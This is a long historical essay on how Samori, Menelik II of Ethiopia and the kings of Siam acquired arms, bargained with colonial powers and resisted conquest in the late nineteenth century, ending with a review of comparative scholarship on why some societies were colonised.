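A good smith could copy a musket of 1800 by taking one apart. Copying weapons became much harder in the second half of the nineteenth century. Legassick (1966), in *Firearms, Horses and Samorian army Organization 1870–1898*, lists four changes: rifling (spiral grooves that spin the bullet), the true cartridge, loading at the breech (the rear of the barrel), and the magazine. The average army weapon had none of these in 1850 and all four in 1890.

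| Stage | Musket, about 1800 | Repeating rifle, about 1890 |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | Wrought iron | Steel of even quality |
| Tools | Forge, files, simple boring machine | Lathes, milling machines, gauges |
| Parts | Filed to fit one gun | Interchangeable |
| Propellant | Saltpetre, charcoal and sulphur | Smokeless powder from a chemical works |
| Ignition | Flint | Primer containing a sensitive explosive |
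| Ammunition | Lead ball and paper | Machine-drawn brass cartridge |

An article in Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words*, reprinted by Dickens Journals Online, explained that the inside of a barrel had to be "mathematically straight" and perfectly smooth. A breech-loader needed an equally precise breech, which had to close tightly enough to hold in hot gas but still open easily after each shot. Its cartridges also had to fit the chamber closely, because one slightly too large would not go in and one slightly too small could split.

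Smokeless powder, which France adopted in 1886 with the Lebel rifle, made chemistry the main difficulty instead of metalwork. A smith could build a rifle that looked like a Lebel and still have no suitable ammunition for it. To make the powder, chemists treated cotton or wood fibre with strong acids and then washed it thoroughly, since badly washed powder could explode in storage. It drove bullets faster than black powder and did not hide the target in smoke or reveal the shooter's position.

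Machine guns widened the gap again. The Maxim gun of the 1880s could fire about 600 rounds a minute, so an army that used it needed cartridges on an industrial scale.

### Samori's gunsmiths

The most successful copying of modern weapons in Africa took place under Samori Touré, a trader turned conqueror whose empire lay mainly in what are now Guinea, Mali and Ivory Coast. He fought the French on and off from 1882 until they captured him in 1898.

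At first Samori's men mostly carried muskets that traders brought from the coast. In the late 1880s a French visitor described a group of eighteen picked riflemen around Samori, only eight with modern rifles. Legassick finds that between mid-1891 and mid-1892 Samori replaced the muskets with breech-loaders and repeaters bought from traders in Freetown, in the British colony of Sierra Leone. The French officer Étienne Péroz, who had once written that Samori's guns had no chance of hitting anything beyond thirty paces, later came under accurate fire from 700 yards.

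Samori had also set up an arms industry by then. He sent smiths to learn at the French armoury in Saint-Louis, in Senegal, and employed 300 to 400 of them. They assembled some guns from the parts of several broken ones, but they also copied French rifles well enough for his soldiers to rely on the copies in battle. Witnesses disagree about whether the smiths copied the single-shot Gras or the Kropatschek, a repeater based on it.

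A history published by Sea Lion Press gives the usual estimate of their output, about twelve guns a week. At that rate, arming 10,000 men would have taken sixteen years. Britain's Royal Small Arms Factory at Enfield was already making about 1,700 rifles a week in 1860 and could have armed them in six weeks. Smithurst (2020), in *The Development, Technology and Application of Mechanised Manufacture to the Enfield Pattern*, traces the change that made this possible, from hand-fitting to machine-made, interchangeable parts.

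The smiths were less successful at making ammunition than guns. They are usually credited with 200 to 300 cartridges a day, which a single Maxim gun could fire in half a minute. Most of Samori's cartridges came from Spandau, the Prussian arsenal near Berlin. When the French captured his store at Tukoro, they found 70,000 cartridges, 80,000 cartridge cases and, by one count, 50 tonnes of powder. He evidently had plenty of powder but far too few cartridges to put it in. Making powder also depended on trade, because the region produced saltpetre and charcoal but had to import sulphur.

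From 1893 the French advance cut many of Samori's routes to the coast, and Legassick describes the search for new suppliers as one of the regime's main concerns until the end. Samori moved his state several hundred miles east, partly to reach traders in the Ivory Coast and the Gold Coast. A shortage of cartridges was only part of the reason he lost, because hunger and exhaustion also wore down his army. But his smiths could not have kept it supplied by themselves, however well they copied a rifle.

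### The Brussels Act

While Samori was rearming, the colonizing powers were trying to stop Africans from buying any modern weapons. Seventeen governments signed the Brussels Act on 2 July 1890, and it took effect on 31 August 1891, according to UK Parliament's *General Act of the Brussels Conference relative to the African Slave Trade*.

The English text in The London Gazette prohibited firearms imports, with exceptions, between 20 degrees north and 22 degrees south, a zone that included most of sub-Saharan Africa. Where a government allowed imports, the guns had to go into a state-controlled warehouse. Officials normally had to refuse to release rifles, magazine guns, breech-loaders or their ammunition, but could release flintlocks and ordinary powder more freely. Governments could still arm their own forces, and travellers could carry weapons for self-defence.

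The Act justified these rules by the part guns played in slave raids and wars between Africans, but the powers had another motive. In *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa*, Brahm (2021) traces the scheme to a German draft that followed a naval blockade of East Africa in 1888–89, and concludes that the scheme served the powers' joint imperial interests. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, wanted to keep Arabs in East Africa from arming against Europeans. The exemption for flintlocks fits this motive, since flintlocks were good enough for slave raids, but an army that had only flintlocks was little threat to colonial troops.

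Enforcement was patchy. Samori did most of his rearming after the Act took effect, through a signatory's port. In March 1895 Hansard recorded a question about 1,500 rifles that had reached Brass, in the Niger delta, where people had attacked a British trading company's station a few weeks earlier. The minister, Sir Edward Grey, agreed that the shipment violated the Act and promised an inquiry.

Rivalry between the powers left other gaps. A British report in Qatar Digital Library's *File 869/1904 Pt 1 'Arms Traffic'* complained that the French at Djibouti made no real effort to stop arms leaving by sea or rail. The official in charge there said he had no force to apply strict rules. Ethiopia could legally import arms for its own authorities because it had joined the Act, and Menelik II used this right on a large scale.

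In 1908 several powers agreed to suspend all sales of guns and ammunition to Africans in one zone for four years, under a protocol published by FCDO (1908). They probably would not have needed the suspension if the earlier rules had worked there. The historian Macola finds that gun-running was still widespread in Central Africa in the early twentieth century.

The Act probably made modern rifles more expensive and harder to replace, especially for rulers far from the coast. But it worked only where a colonial government controlled the ports and roads and wanted to enforce it. French troops on the routes from Freetown did Samori more harm than the Act did.

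### Making or buying

For most of the century, buying weapons was cheaper and much faster than making them. Pawełczak (2025), in *Firearms in the East African Hinterland and Their Impact on the Military*, reports that a British musket cost about 3.25 to 4.25 Maria Theresa dollars on the East African coast in the 1840s. By the 1880s a Winchester repeater, probably used, could cost as little as 2 to 2.5 dollars. European armies were replacing their rifles every decade or two and selling the old ones. The 1,000 dollars that Tewodros gave each craftsman for the first successful mortar would have bought at least 400 Winchesters at that later price, though carrying them inland would have added to the cost.

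Traders could also deliver far more guns than any local workshop could make. Zanzibar imported 80,000 to 100,000 guns in 1888. Samori's smiths would have needed at least 128 years to make as many.

Some imported guns were defective. Pawełczak cites a report of guns that fell apart after four or five shots, and a Hamburg firm's agent wrote that its muskets had killed 30 people in the port of Kilwa. Damp also ruined stored powder. A ruler with skilled gunsmiths could test guns before paying for them and keep them working, so a workshop was worth having even if it never made a complete rifle.

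The more serious danger was dependence on the seller. Samori signed a treaty with France, believing the French would supply him with modern weapons. Legassick writes that they never intended to, and they began giving repeaters to his enemy Tiéba instead. British traders were more useful to Samori because their government was France's rival, but he still needed an open road to Freetown.

A long war makes this choice harder, because an army uses up cartridges much faster than rifles. Suppose a ruler has 5,000 riflemen, each of whom fires 100 rounds a year, and a workshop that makes 250 cartridges a day:

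Needed each year: 5,000 × 100 = 500,000

Made each year: 250 × 365 = about 91,000

Shortfall: about 409,000 a year

He needs about two million cartridges in store to fight for five years if the enemy closes his trade routes. The 70,000 at Tukoro would have covered the shortfall for two months. These estimates use an invented rate of fire, and soldiers could save ammunition by avoiding battle, as Samori's often did, or by refilling used cases if they had primers. But even if each man fired 40 rounds a year, the workshop would make less than half of what the army needed.

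By the 1880s, the most practical policy was to buy rifles and cartridges from several rival suppliers while the routes were open, and to have local smiths repair guns, make bullets and refill cartridge cases. Choosing one model also helped. Samori's men carried Winchesters, Mausers, Chassepots and several kinds of Gras, so a captured box of cartridges might fit only some of their rifles. Altering some of the Mausers to fire the Gras cartridge may have helped him more than a few extra rifles would have.

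## Buying arms and buying time: Ethiopia and Siam

Menelik II of Ethiopia bought rifles abroad rather than try to revive Tewodros's foundry. Samori had also bought rifles, but Menelik bought far more, from more sellers, and in 1896 his army destroyed an Italian one at Adwa. Siam, now Thailand, lost its only battle with a European power in these years. It gave up land and legal rights while its kings built a government that could keep the rest. Both countries stayed independent when Europeans took nearly all their neighbours.

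### Italian rifles for an Ethiopian king

In the early 1880s Menelik was king of Shewa, in central Ethiopia, and a reluctant vassal of Emperor Yohannes IV. *Remington "Rolling Blocks" in the Horn of Africa* (Dunn, 1994) recounts how Yohannes captured almost 20,000 Remington rifles by destroying two Egyptian armies in 1875 and 1876. Italy wanted territory near the Red Sea and tried to weaken Yohannes by arming Menelik. In 1881 its envoy, Count Pietro Antonelli, negotiated an understanding that sent Menelik 5,000 Remingtons. Belgian gunmakers had made the rifles for the Pope's army, and Italy could spare them because they did not take Italian ammunition.

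Menelik gained from this attempt at divide and rule. While Yohannes fought the Italians and the Sudanese, Menelik collected arms and conquered his southern neighbours. Yohannes died fighting the Sudanese in March 1889, and Menelik claimed the throne. On 2 May he signed a treaty of friendship with Italy at Wuchale.

The *Treaty of Wuchale* gave Italy Asmara and part of the northern highlands, where Menelik had little control anyway. Article 6 let the emperor, and nobody else in Ethiopia, import arms through the Italian-held port of Massawa, with Italian soldiers to escort the caravans to the border. This helped Menelik against Yohannes's son Mengesha, who held Tigray in the north and also claimed the throne.

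### The two texts of Article 17

The war that followed grew out of Article 17, on Ethiopia's dealings with other governments. In the Italian text, the emperor "consente di servirsi" (consents to make use) of the Italian government for all such dealings. Italy read this as requiring him to go through Rome. Under the Amharic text, he could do so if he wished. Article 19 stated that the two versions agreed perfectly and were equally official, so neither took precedence.

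Giglio (1965), in *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli*, puts most of the blame on Francesco Crispi, the Italian prime minister. In this account, Antonelli brought a draft from Rome that obliged Menelik to use Italy as a go-between, with permission to change or drop the article. Menelik refused the obligation, and the two men agreed to make it an option. The Amharic text recorded the change, but Antonelli left the Italian wording alone because he gave more weight to their spoken agreement than to the written text. Crispi then ignored Antonelli's advice and notified the European powers of the article in October 1889, to establish a protectorate that Rome had not originally intended. This account is generous to Antonelli, an experienced envoy who knew Amharic and still let two contradictory texts go forward for signature.

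Menelik learned of the claim in 1890, when Queen Victoria replied to a letter from him that Britain would communicate with him through Italy. He protested to the Italian king. In April 1891 he sent the European powers a circular that set out his borders and warned that he would not stand by while distant powers divided Africa. By then he had certainly recognised the threat, and he was able to act on it.

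He waited until February 1893 to announce that the treaty would end in May 1894, five years after he had signed it. Article 16 allowed either side to seek changes after five years with a year's notice, so he was roughly following the treaty's timetable. Rubenson (1964), in *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichale Treaty*, traces the war to his refusal of Italian protection and the failure of diplomacy to settle the matter.

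### What Menelik bought, and who paid

Menelik had used the years since 1889 to buy arms, some of them from Italy. According to a blog post, *Treaty of Wichale / Uccialli*, his cousin Ras Makonnen (*ras* was a title for a great lord) arranged a loan of four million lire on a visit to Italy in 1889. Half was to come in silver, and the rest was to stay in an Italian bank for purchases in Europe. Customs revenue from Harar, a trading city that Menelik had conquered in 1887, secured the loan.

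The Macmillan textbook *Ways of the World with Sources* lists Russia, France, Germany, Britain and Italy among Menelik's arms suppliers. France was especially useful because it had a port on the Gulf of Aden and did not want Italy to control Ethiopia. When Italian supplies stopped, Menelik imported more arms from other suppliers, and according to the blog Weapons and Warfare, Makonnen became a key figure in this trade as governor of Harar. Çakar describes another key figure, Sarkis Terzian, a former fur and ivory merchant who brought European arms to Ethiopia under the emperor's patronage.

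United Nations University's *Firearms in rural and traditional Ethiopia and human rights* estimates that the Ethiopians had 100,000 to 110,000 rifles and 40 cannon at Adwa. Some came from Yohannes's victories, and regional lords kept their own stocks, so Menelik did not buy them all himself. Most of the rifles were single-shot breech-loaders, and French Gras and Italian Vetterli models were replacing the Remingtons. As in Samori's army, the mixture made it hard to supply the right cartridges. Ethiopians also used Remington cartridges as small change, which probably made supply harder still.

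Menelik ordered another 100,000 rifles and ten million cartridges from Hamburg, but the German government blocked the sale. United Nations University concludes that the result at Adwa made both the order and the embargo unnecessary. That conclusion relies on hindsight, because Menelik might have gone to war short of ammunition if France and Russia had also refused.

He paid largely in ivory, gold and coffee, much of it from the south and east. Rifles helped his armies conquer Oromo and other peoples there, which gave him more goods to trade for arms. Many of these peoples had hardly any guns. The kingdom of Jimma, which submitted to him in the 1880s, reportedly had only 50 rifles and a few pistols in 1882.

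Menelik's conquests are a serious objection to treating him simply as a defender of independence, because the people he conquered also faced a stronger newcomer with better weapons. His circular of 1891 claimed land as far as Khartoum and Lake Victoria, and in 1897 Britain ceded Somali territory to him without asking the Somalis. These conquests probably made Ethiopia harder for Italy to defeat, but the people who paid for its defence included many it had just conquered.

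### Bringing the lords into one army

Ethiopia's regional lords had their own soldiers, and Italy hoped, with reason, that some would stay neutral or change sides. Mengesha had sworn friendship with Italian officials in 1891. Tekle Haymanot, king of Gojjam, had lost a war to Menelik in 1882 and spent time as his prisoner.

When Mengesha found the Italians would not back him against Menelik, he went to Addis Ababa in June 1894 and submitted to the emperor. Menelik left him in charge of most of Tigray. In January 1895 Mengesha attacked the Italians at Coatit with about 12,000 riflemen and lost to a force of fewer than 4,000, most of them Eritreans. The Italians then occupied much of Tigray, so by the end of the year he needed Menelik's army to recover his own province.

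Menelik used several methods to hold his alliance together. Ras Mikael of Wello, a powerful Oromo lord, had married one of Menelik's daughters, and Ras Wele was the brother of Menelik's wife, Empress Taytu. In September 1895 Menelik called the country to arms and threatened to punish anyone fit to fight who stayed at home, which reduced the temptation to leave the fighting to others. The threat was credible because he was already the strongest ruler in the country and controlled the best sources of rifles.

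Makonnen, Mikael, Wele, Mengesha and Tekle Haymanot all marched. On 7 December about 30,000 men under Makonnen and other lords overran an Italian force of about 2,350 at Amba Alagi. In February 1896 Ras Sebhat, a Tigrayan lord who had been serving with the Italians, changed sides and began attacking their supply lines.

Tecumseh had to persuade nations that could go home, whereas Menelik could reward his lords with offices and land or take them away. Each lord already commanded an army that knew how to march and fight under him.

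### Feeding a hundred thousand people

Rinderpest, a cattle plague, had reached Ethiopia in about 1888 and killed most of its cattle, including plough oxen. Drought and locusts worsened the famine that followed, which lasted until about 1892. A common estimate that a third of the population died is little more than a guess.

Ethiopian armies had traditionally carried little food and taken what they needed from the people they passed. After the famine, this could have ruined the countryside before the army reached the Italians. In 1892 Menelik introduced a tithe on crops to feed his soldiers, and in 1895 he had grain stored along the route. He also waited until after the rainy season to march, when the roads were dry and the new harvest was coming in.

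A rough calculation shows how long such stores could last. If each soldier ate a kilogram of grain a day:

Needed each day: 100,000 × 1 kg = 100 tonnes

Mule loads each day: 100 tonnes ÷ 100 kg = 1,000

Needed for 90 days: 9,000 tonnes

The wives, servants and porters who travelled with the army may have doubled these amounts. By late February 1896 Menelik's soldiers had eaten most of the food around Adwa, and he planned to leave within days.

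### Adwa, 1 March 1896

General Oreste Baratieri, the governor of Eritrea, faced this army with between 14,500 and 17,800 men, many of them Eritrean, and 56 guns. He held a strong position and guessed that Menelik was running short of food, but he had only a few days' supplies himself. Crispi had sent him a telegram that all but accused him of cowardice, and on 29 February Baratieri's brigade commanders urged him to attack.

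Baratieri's army was already outnumbered by at least four to one when he divided it. Relying on a poor sketch map, he sent three brigades forward that night along separate mountain tracks, with a fourth behind them. General Matteo Albertone's brigade went to the wrong hill, well ahead of the others, and had to fight a large part of Menelik's army alone. The Ethiopians broke it in the morning and then defeated the other brigades, which were too far apart to support one another.

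The Ethiopians' breech-loaders were good enough to deprive the Italians of the advantage that European troops usually had in Africa. The Ethiopians were also better supplied with water. Weapons and Warfare reports that Taytu had at least 10,000 women carrying water to the warriors, while the Italians went thirsty all day.

Italy lost about 6,000 dead and 3,865 prisoners, more than half its force. Estimates of the Ethiopian dead range from about 3,900 to 7,000. The victors cut off the right hands and left feet of hundreds of Eritrean prisoners, whom they regarded as traitors.

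Crispi's government fell within days. In October the Treaty of Addis Ababa cancelled the Treaty of Wuchale and recognised Ethiopia as independent. Italy kept Eritrea, which Menelik did not try to take because his army was hungry and Italian reinforcements were landing. Britain and France, whose colonies bordered Ethiopia, soon made treaties with him too.

Menelik was lucky in his enemy's timing. If Baratieri had waited two more days, the Ethiopian army would probably have started home, and Italy could have fought a weaker one later. If Italy had invaded during the famine, Menelik could hardly have gathered such an army. He was also lucky to face Italy, which had been united for only 25 years and had a weaker army than Britain, France or Germany. Even with this luck, he needed a large, well-armed army in the right place when Baratieri made his mistake.

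Adwa protected Ethiopia for almost forty years. Italy invaded again in October 1935, this time with tanks, aircraft and poison gas. The arms-making powers had imposed an embargo, so Ethiopia could no longer benefit from competition between sellers as it had under Menelik. Its soldiers still carried thousands of Remingtons. Italy took Addis Ababa in May 1936 and occupied the country for five years. United Nations University suggests that Ethiopia's guerrillas would have been better equipped if its rulers had continued Tewodros's experiment. They might have been, but Tewodros's arms works had never made a rifle, and anti-aircraft guns were much harder to make.

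### Siam learns to bargain

Siam's rulers had watched Britain defeat neighbouring Burma in 1824–26 and again in 1852. King Mongkut, who came to the throne in 1851, had spent 27 years as a monk and learned English and Latin from missionaries. He recognised both Britain and France as threats. In 1867, after France had made Cambodia a protectorate, he wrote to his envoy in Paris that Siam had to choose between befriending France, the crocodile upriver, and clinging to Britain, the whale at sea.

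In 1855 King Mongkut received Sir John Bowring, the governor of Hong Kong, with cigars and wine and talked to him in English. Hopper's *Why Thailand was never colonized* calls the treaty they negotiated "by no means generous". It capped import duties at 3% and exempted British subjects from Siamese courts (extraterritoriality). But Siam remained sovereign and lost no land, whereas Burma had lost several provinces and had to pay an indemnity of £1 million after its first war with Britain.

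The Bowring Treaty also ended royal trading monopolies, and other Western governments soon obtained similar terms. Mongkut had secured peace by giving up control of his tariffs and part of his legal system. His son Chulalongkorn, who became king in 1868 and began to rule in his own right in 1873, had to find other revenue and regain those powers.

### Chulalongkorn's reforms

Much of the tax that people paid never reached the king, because officials and private tax collectors kept it. In 1873 Chulalongkorn set up a central office to supervise revenue, a reform meant to keep Europeans out. The office threatened powerful nobles and his cousin, the "second king", who had his own palace and troops. The quarrel that followed nearly led to fighting in the winter of 1874–75, which could have given Europeans a reason to intervene. The British mediated, and Chulalongkorn then moved more slowly for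 about ten years.

In 1892 King Chulalongkorn replaced overlapping departments with ministries that each had a defined job. His half-brother Prince Damrong, the interior minister, grouped the provinces under commissioners from Bangkok, who gradually took over taxes, courts and police from hereditary local lords. Government revenue rose from about 15 million baht in 1892 to more than 50 million by 1907. The money paid for railways, schools, salaries and a standing army.

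Chulalongkorn replaced the nobles' levies with professional units under royal command, hired foreign instructors and sent princes to the Prussian military academy. The army was useful against rebels but could not have stopped France or Britain. The British foreign secretary, Lord Kimberley, told a Siamese prince this in 1894 and advised Siam not to waste money on its forces.

Hopper also emphasises Siam's image. The court dressed in Western clothes, abolished slavery in stages and presented an old stone inscription as proof of an ancient Thai civilisation. These measures made it harder for Europeans to say that Siam needed civilising, and probably helped its diplomats get a hearing. But by Hopper's own account, King Mindon of Burma also built telegraph lines and modern schools, and Britain annexed his country anyway. Most of Siam's reforms came after 1892, too late to help much in its worst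 crisis.

### The French gunboats of 1893

French colonialists wanted the east bank of the Mekong, which they hoped would become a trade route into southern China. Siam saw the danger coming. Jeshurun (1970), in *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam*, shows from British records that the Siamese legation in London asked for a limited form of British protectorate in November 1892. A month later it offered that Siam would never cede territory without British approval if Britain would defend the country. The foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, rejected both proposals because he did not want to provoke France. In April 1893 his officials advised Siam to give up part of the east bank "and save the rest".

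On 13 July two French gunboats forced their way past the forts at Paknam, at the mouth of Bangkok's river. Sixteen Siamese and three Frenchmen died. A week later France gave Siam 24 hours to accept its demands. Rosebery had again refused to help, but at the end of the month he and his ambassador in Paris did threaten war. Jeshurun concludes that they thought France was about to seize Battambang and Siem Reap, two provinces uncomfortably close to Bangkok, and made the threat for that reason.

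France did not take them that year. In October, Siam gave up the land east of the Mekong, agreed to keep its troops out of a 25-kilometre strip on the west bank, and paid three million francs.

### How Britain and France agreed to leave the centre alone

Siam's diplomats kept trying to make Britain and France afraid of each other. In July 1894 Britain's acting representative in Bangkok reported rumours that Prince Svasti, a half-brother of the king, was negotiating for a French protectorate. London suspected that Siamese officials were telling him alarming stories, but the report worried Kimberley enough that he reconsidered British policy. In December the Siamese legation said it might ask Britain and France to take the country under joint guidance.

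Kimberley wanted a joint guarantee of Siam's independence and looked for something to trade for it. In March 1895 he had 130 Gurkha soldiers occupy Mong Sing, a small town east of the upper Mekong that France wanted. His successor, Lord Salisbury, completed the bargain on 15 January 1896.

In the declaration, printed in The London Gazette, Britain and France agreed not to send armed forces into the basin of the Menam (Bangkok's river) or some neighbouring areas without each other's consent. Neither could seek special privileges there or help a third power to intervene. In a despatch published with it, Salisbury explained that Britain had chosen this area because of the area's trade, and insisted that Siam's rights to the rest of its territory were as strong as ever.

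Privately he admitted that Siam might think the two powers had abandoned everything outside the area. Within weeks the Siamese legation tested his assurance by advertising for Englishmen to work as commissioners near the French border, and the Foreign Office forbade it. Britain and France had neither consulted Siam about the declaration nor promised to defend the country. The *Declaration concerning Siam, Madagascar, and the New Hebrides* (FCDO, 1905) confirmed the arrangement in 1904. France now recognised British influence west of the Menam basin, and Britain recognised French influence to the east.

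### Land for jurisdiction

Siam gave up most of these outer territories over the next few years.

| Year | To | Territory | Rough area (square miles) | What Siam got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | France | Lao lands east of the Mekong | 80,000 | An end to the blockade |
| 1904 | France | Lao lands west of the Mekong; part of northern Cambodia | 14,000 | French withdrawal from the port of Chanthaburi |
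| 1907 | France | Battambang, Siem Reap, Sisophon | 14,000 | Trat and Dan Sai returned; jurisdiction over France's Asian subjects |
| 1909 | Britain | Kedah, Perlis, Kelantan, Terengganu | 15,000 | Jurisdiction over British subjects, with safeguards; a railway loan |

These areas, estimated from modern boundaries, total about 123,000 square miles, compared with 198,000 for present-day Thailand. Siam therefore lost about 38% of the combined area, close to Hopper's figure of around 40%.

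The last two treaties show how legal reform helped Siam recover authority over foreigners. Extraterritoriality had come to cover many more people than European merchants, because British and French consuls also registered Asians with a connection to their colonies, including Lao, Khmer and Burmese residents of Siam. Siamese courts had no jurisdiction over anyone registered this way, and each registration gave a consul another reason to interfere. France could in principle have used registration to weaken Bangkok's control over large districts without moving the border.

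European governments justified this privilege by saying that Siamese law was unfit for their subjects. Chulalongkorn hired Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, a Belgian jurist, as his general adviser. Belgian law resembled French law, but Belgium had no designs on Siam. Siam built new courts, trained judges and issued a modern penal code in 1908.

Siam could then offer France and Britain courts they might accept, along with land they wanted. Jeshurun finds that the negotiations over the Malay states began with an offer from Edward Strobel, Siam's American general adviser. Siam controlled those states only loosely, and keeping them would probably have led to more quarrels with Britain. The 1909 treaty placed British subjects under Siamese jurisdiction, though European legal advisers sat in many of their cases. Siam finished its law codes in 1935, and the last special rights ended a few years later.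 Legal reform was not enough by itself, but without it Siam would have had little chance of trading land for jurisdiction.

### Was Siam saved by its rivals?

Judging by the British records, Siam survived largely because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their empires. In August 1893 Rosebery told the prime minister that Britain's two interests in Siam were to keep France, a great military power, off the eastern frontier of its Indian empire and to prevent French tariffs from destroying a trade that Britain almost monopolised. Siam could not have survived by diplomacy alone if either empire had been willing to let the other take it.

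But a buffer needs a government that can keep order and honour agreements. When Kimberley listed his choices in 1894, he noted that a British protectorate would require a considerable military force. Officials in London also worried that if the government in Bangkok broke down, someone might invite the French in. Chulalongkorn's reforms made it less risky for both powers to leave Siam alone, though they did more to preserve the bargain after 1896 than to bring it about.

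Others argue that Siam was also an expanding power. Thongchai Winichakul's *Siam Mapped* (1994) describes the lands along the Mekong as belonging to small rulers who often paid tribute to more than one overlord, with no exact borders drawn between them. Siam and France both sent soldiers and surveyors to turn these overlapping claims into exclusive ones. A summary by the Japan Foundation describes Siam as "on par with colonialists". Some of the land that Siam "lost" in 1893 had therefore never been fully under its control.

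In *The Empire of Siam*, Le Minh Khai notes that scholars have called Siam both a semi-colony and a colonial power. Amornpradubku's doctoral thesis (2023) takes the second view of the new provincial system, describing Siam as the colonial master of three annexed regions. People living under that system had reasons to agree. In 1901–02 rebels fought Bangkok's officials in the northeast and the north, and the government deposed the raja of Patani in the south.

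Thai nationalists have used both Siam's survival and its losses. In a review of a book by Shane Strate, Chachavalpongpun (2016) contrasts the familiar boast that Siam was never colonised with a second story about unequal treaties and stolen territory, which governments have used for their own purposes. Both stories largely leave out people in the borderlands who had wanted neither Bangkok nor Paris to rule them.

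### What Ethiopia and Siam had

Menelik and Chulalongkorn each inherited a state and then had several years to strengthen it. They could also exploit competition between outside powers. The societies that lost usually lacked at least one of these advantages.

| Leader | State | Outside powers | From recognition to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menelik | An empire of regional lords with their own armies | Several sold him arms, some to obstruct Italy | 1890–1895 |
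| Mongkut, Chulalongkorn | A kingdom with a capital, taxes and diplomats | Britain and France each feared the other would take it | By 1867–1893 |
| Tipu Sultan | A well-organised kingdom | France was too far away and weak at sea | By 1785–1790 |
| Tecumseh | No common government | Only Britain helped, and it later made peace without the nations | By 1809–1811 |
| Witbooi | A small community with a few hundred fighters | Britain did not intervene | 1892–1893 |

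The dates in the last column are approximate because they depend on when a leader's words or actions first show recognition of the threat. They suggest that time alone was not enough. Tipu had about as many years as Menelik, but he had no nearby power with a strong reason to keep him supplied.

African Arguments' *The Untold Story of the Battle of Adowa* credits Menelik's success to his ability to build the institutions and technology needed to resist an industrial power, which it says Samori, the Asante and Dahomey lacked. This is partly fair, since Menelik organised supplies and lords on a scale few other African rulers could match. But Samori also had a state and modern rifles. He faced a stronger enemy than Italy, and one that could cut his supply routes. Italy controlled Massawa but could not close the French port or the road to Harar.

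## How far the pattern holds, and how far it carries over to AI

Tipu, Tecumseh and Witbooi saw the danger about as clearly as Menelik and Chulalongkorn did, but lost. These few well-known cases cannot show how common this was. Several scholars have compared conquests across many more societies, and their findings support some parts of the pattern better than others.

### Local allies and local divisions

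In *Networks of Domination* (2014), the political scientist Paul MacDonald asks why some European conquests were quick and cheap while others ended in ruin. He used British archives to compare campaigns in India (1798–1805), southern Africa (1842–54) and Nigeria (1884–97), and added the American occupation of Iraq. He concludes that conquest was easiest where the newcomers already had many ties to local leaders who had few ties to one another. The newcomers had learned through trade and diplomacy whom they could rely on for soldiers and information, while leaders with few ties to one another struggled to organise resistance.

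Unity therefore matters more than arms in MacDonald's account. Three reviewers questioned parts of it in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6* (McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015). Peter Liberman thinks the evidence for local division is stronger than the evidence for earlier ties, because Britain conquered the divided peoples of the Niger delta without many such ties. He also doubts that leaders were divided because they had little contact with each other. Members of Awadh's royal family presumably knew each other well, but when their ruler died in 1797 they competed for British help to succeed him.

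Liberman's best objection is that weapons probably explain the timing of such conquests better than internal division does. Nearly half of those since 1815 took place in the 1880s and 1890s, when European armies had new rifles that spread slowly elsewhere. It is unlikely that so many societies became more divided in the same twenty years. MacDonald cites Ethiopia's victory at Adwa as evidence against the importance of European arms, but Liberman points out that Menelik had an unusually large stock of modern rifles.

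Adria Lawrence adds that unity can also make surrender easier, as in 1940, when a single French government accepted defeat for the whole country. Newcomers can create divisions too. In 1904 a Moroccan bandit named Raisuni took Europeans hostage and demanded control of Tangier. France insisted that the sultan give in, which strengthened his rivals. France later argued that Morocco had become ungovernable and needed a protector.

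### Weapons, states and alliances

J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* (2019) challenges the idea that Europeans had a general military advantage before industrialisation. The massed musketeers who dominated European battlefields almost never fought overseas, where expeditions were tiny. Sharman's article *Myths of military revolution* attributes early European expansion to local allies and, above all, to deference towards powerful non-European states. Sharman also argues that states that copied European armies often became easier to conquer than peoples who used irregular tactics.

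Sharman usefully warns against assuming that a threatened ruler only needed better guns. But he gives too little weight to money and sea power, both of which helped the East India Company defeat Mysore. His argument is strongest for the centuries before 1750, but most rulers who tried to buy or copy European weapons lived later.

Philip Hoffman, an economic historian at Caltech, gives weapons a much larger role. According to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, Europeans conquered or colonised more than 80% of the world between 1492 and 1914. Hoffman explains this with a tournament model, in which rulers spend heavily on war to win a valuable prize and learn from each round of fighting. Eloranta's (2016) review of Hoffman's book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, lists four conditions that Europe met: frequent war, high military spending, heavy use of gunpowder weapons,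 and few obstacles to improving them. China taxed its people lightly and devoted much of its effort to defence against nomads, so it put less into guns and ships.

A ruler who saw the danger could buy the latest European rifle, but he could not easily reproduce the centuries of military competition that had produced it. Eloranta finds the tournament model persuasive but thinks Hoffman says too little about how rulers paid for war. Cheap loans from merchants gave Britain and the Netherlands a large advantage, much as Indian lenders helped the Company.

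*Who Was Colonized and When?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016) uses statistics to test what affected whether and when non-European countries were colonised. It finds that European powers were less likely to colonise societies that had long histories of farming and statehood and had adopted more technology by 1500. When they did colonise such societies, they tended to do so later. Distance from Europe, disease and latitude also mattered, but their effects depended more on which countries were in the sample.

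These findings suggest that recognising a threat can explain only a limited part of what happened. In 1500 hardly anyone outside Europe could have recognised a European threat, yet conditions in that year help predict outcomes centuries later. An old state already had taxes, officials and some means of making its provinces act together. A ruler could not create these quickly after a warning.

Even established states often failed to unite. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines eight groups of states outside modern Europe to see whether threatened states combined against a rising power. Often they did not, or did so too late, partly because of free riding, and one state came to dominate. A companion book by Kaufman, Wohlforth and colleagues includes ancient China, where Qin had conquered its six main rivals by 221 BC despite repeated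 alliances against it. Such failures are therefore much older than European empires, and they occurred between neighbours with similar weapons.

### The leaders history remembers

None of these studies measured how early or how accurately leaders recognised a threat. The individual cases are not a reliable substitute, because Witbooi and Tecumseh are famous partly for having seen the danger, and a chief who missed it and quickly lost his land is much less likely to have a biography.

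Choosing cases this way can make foresight look useless. Take a hundred threatened societies, with invented figures:

| | Societies | Survived | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders recognised the threat | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| Leaders did not | 60 | 3 | 57 |

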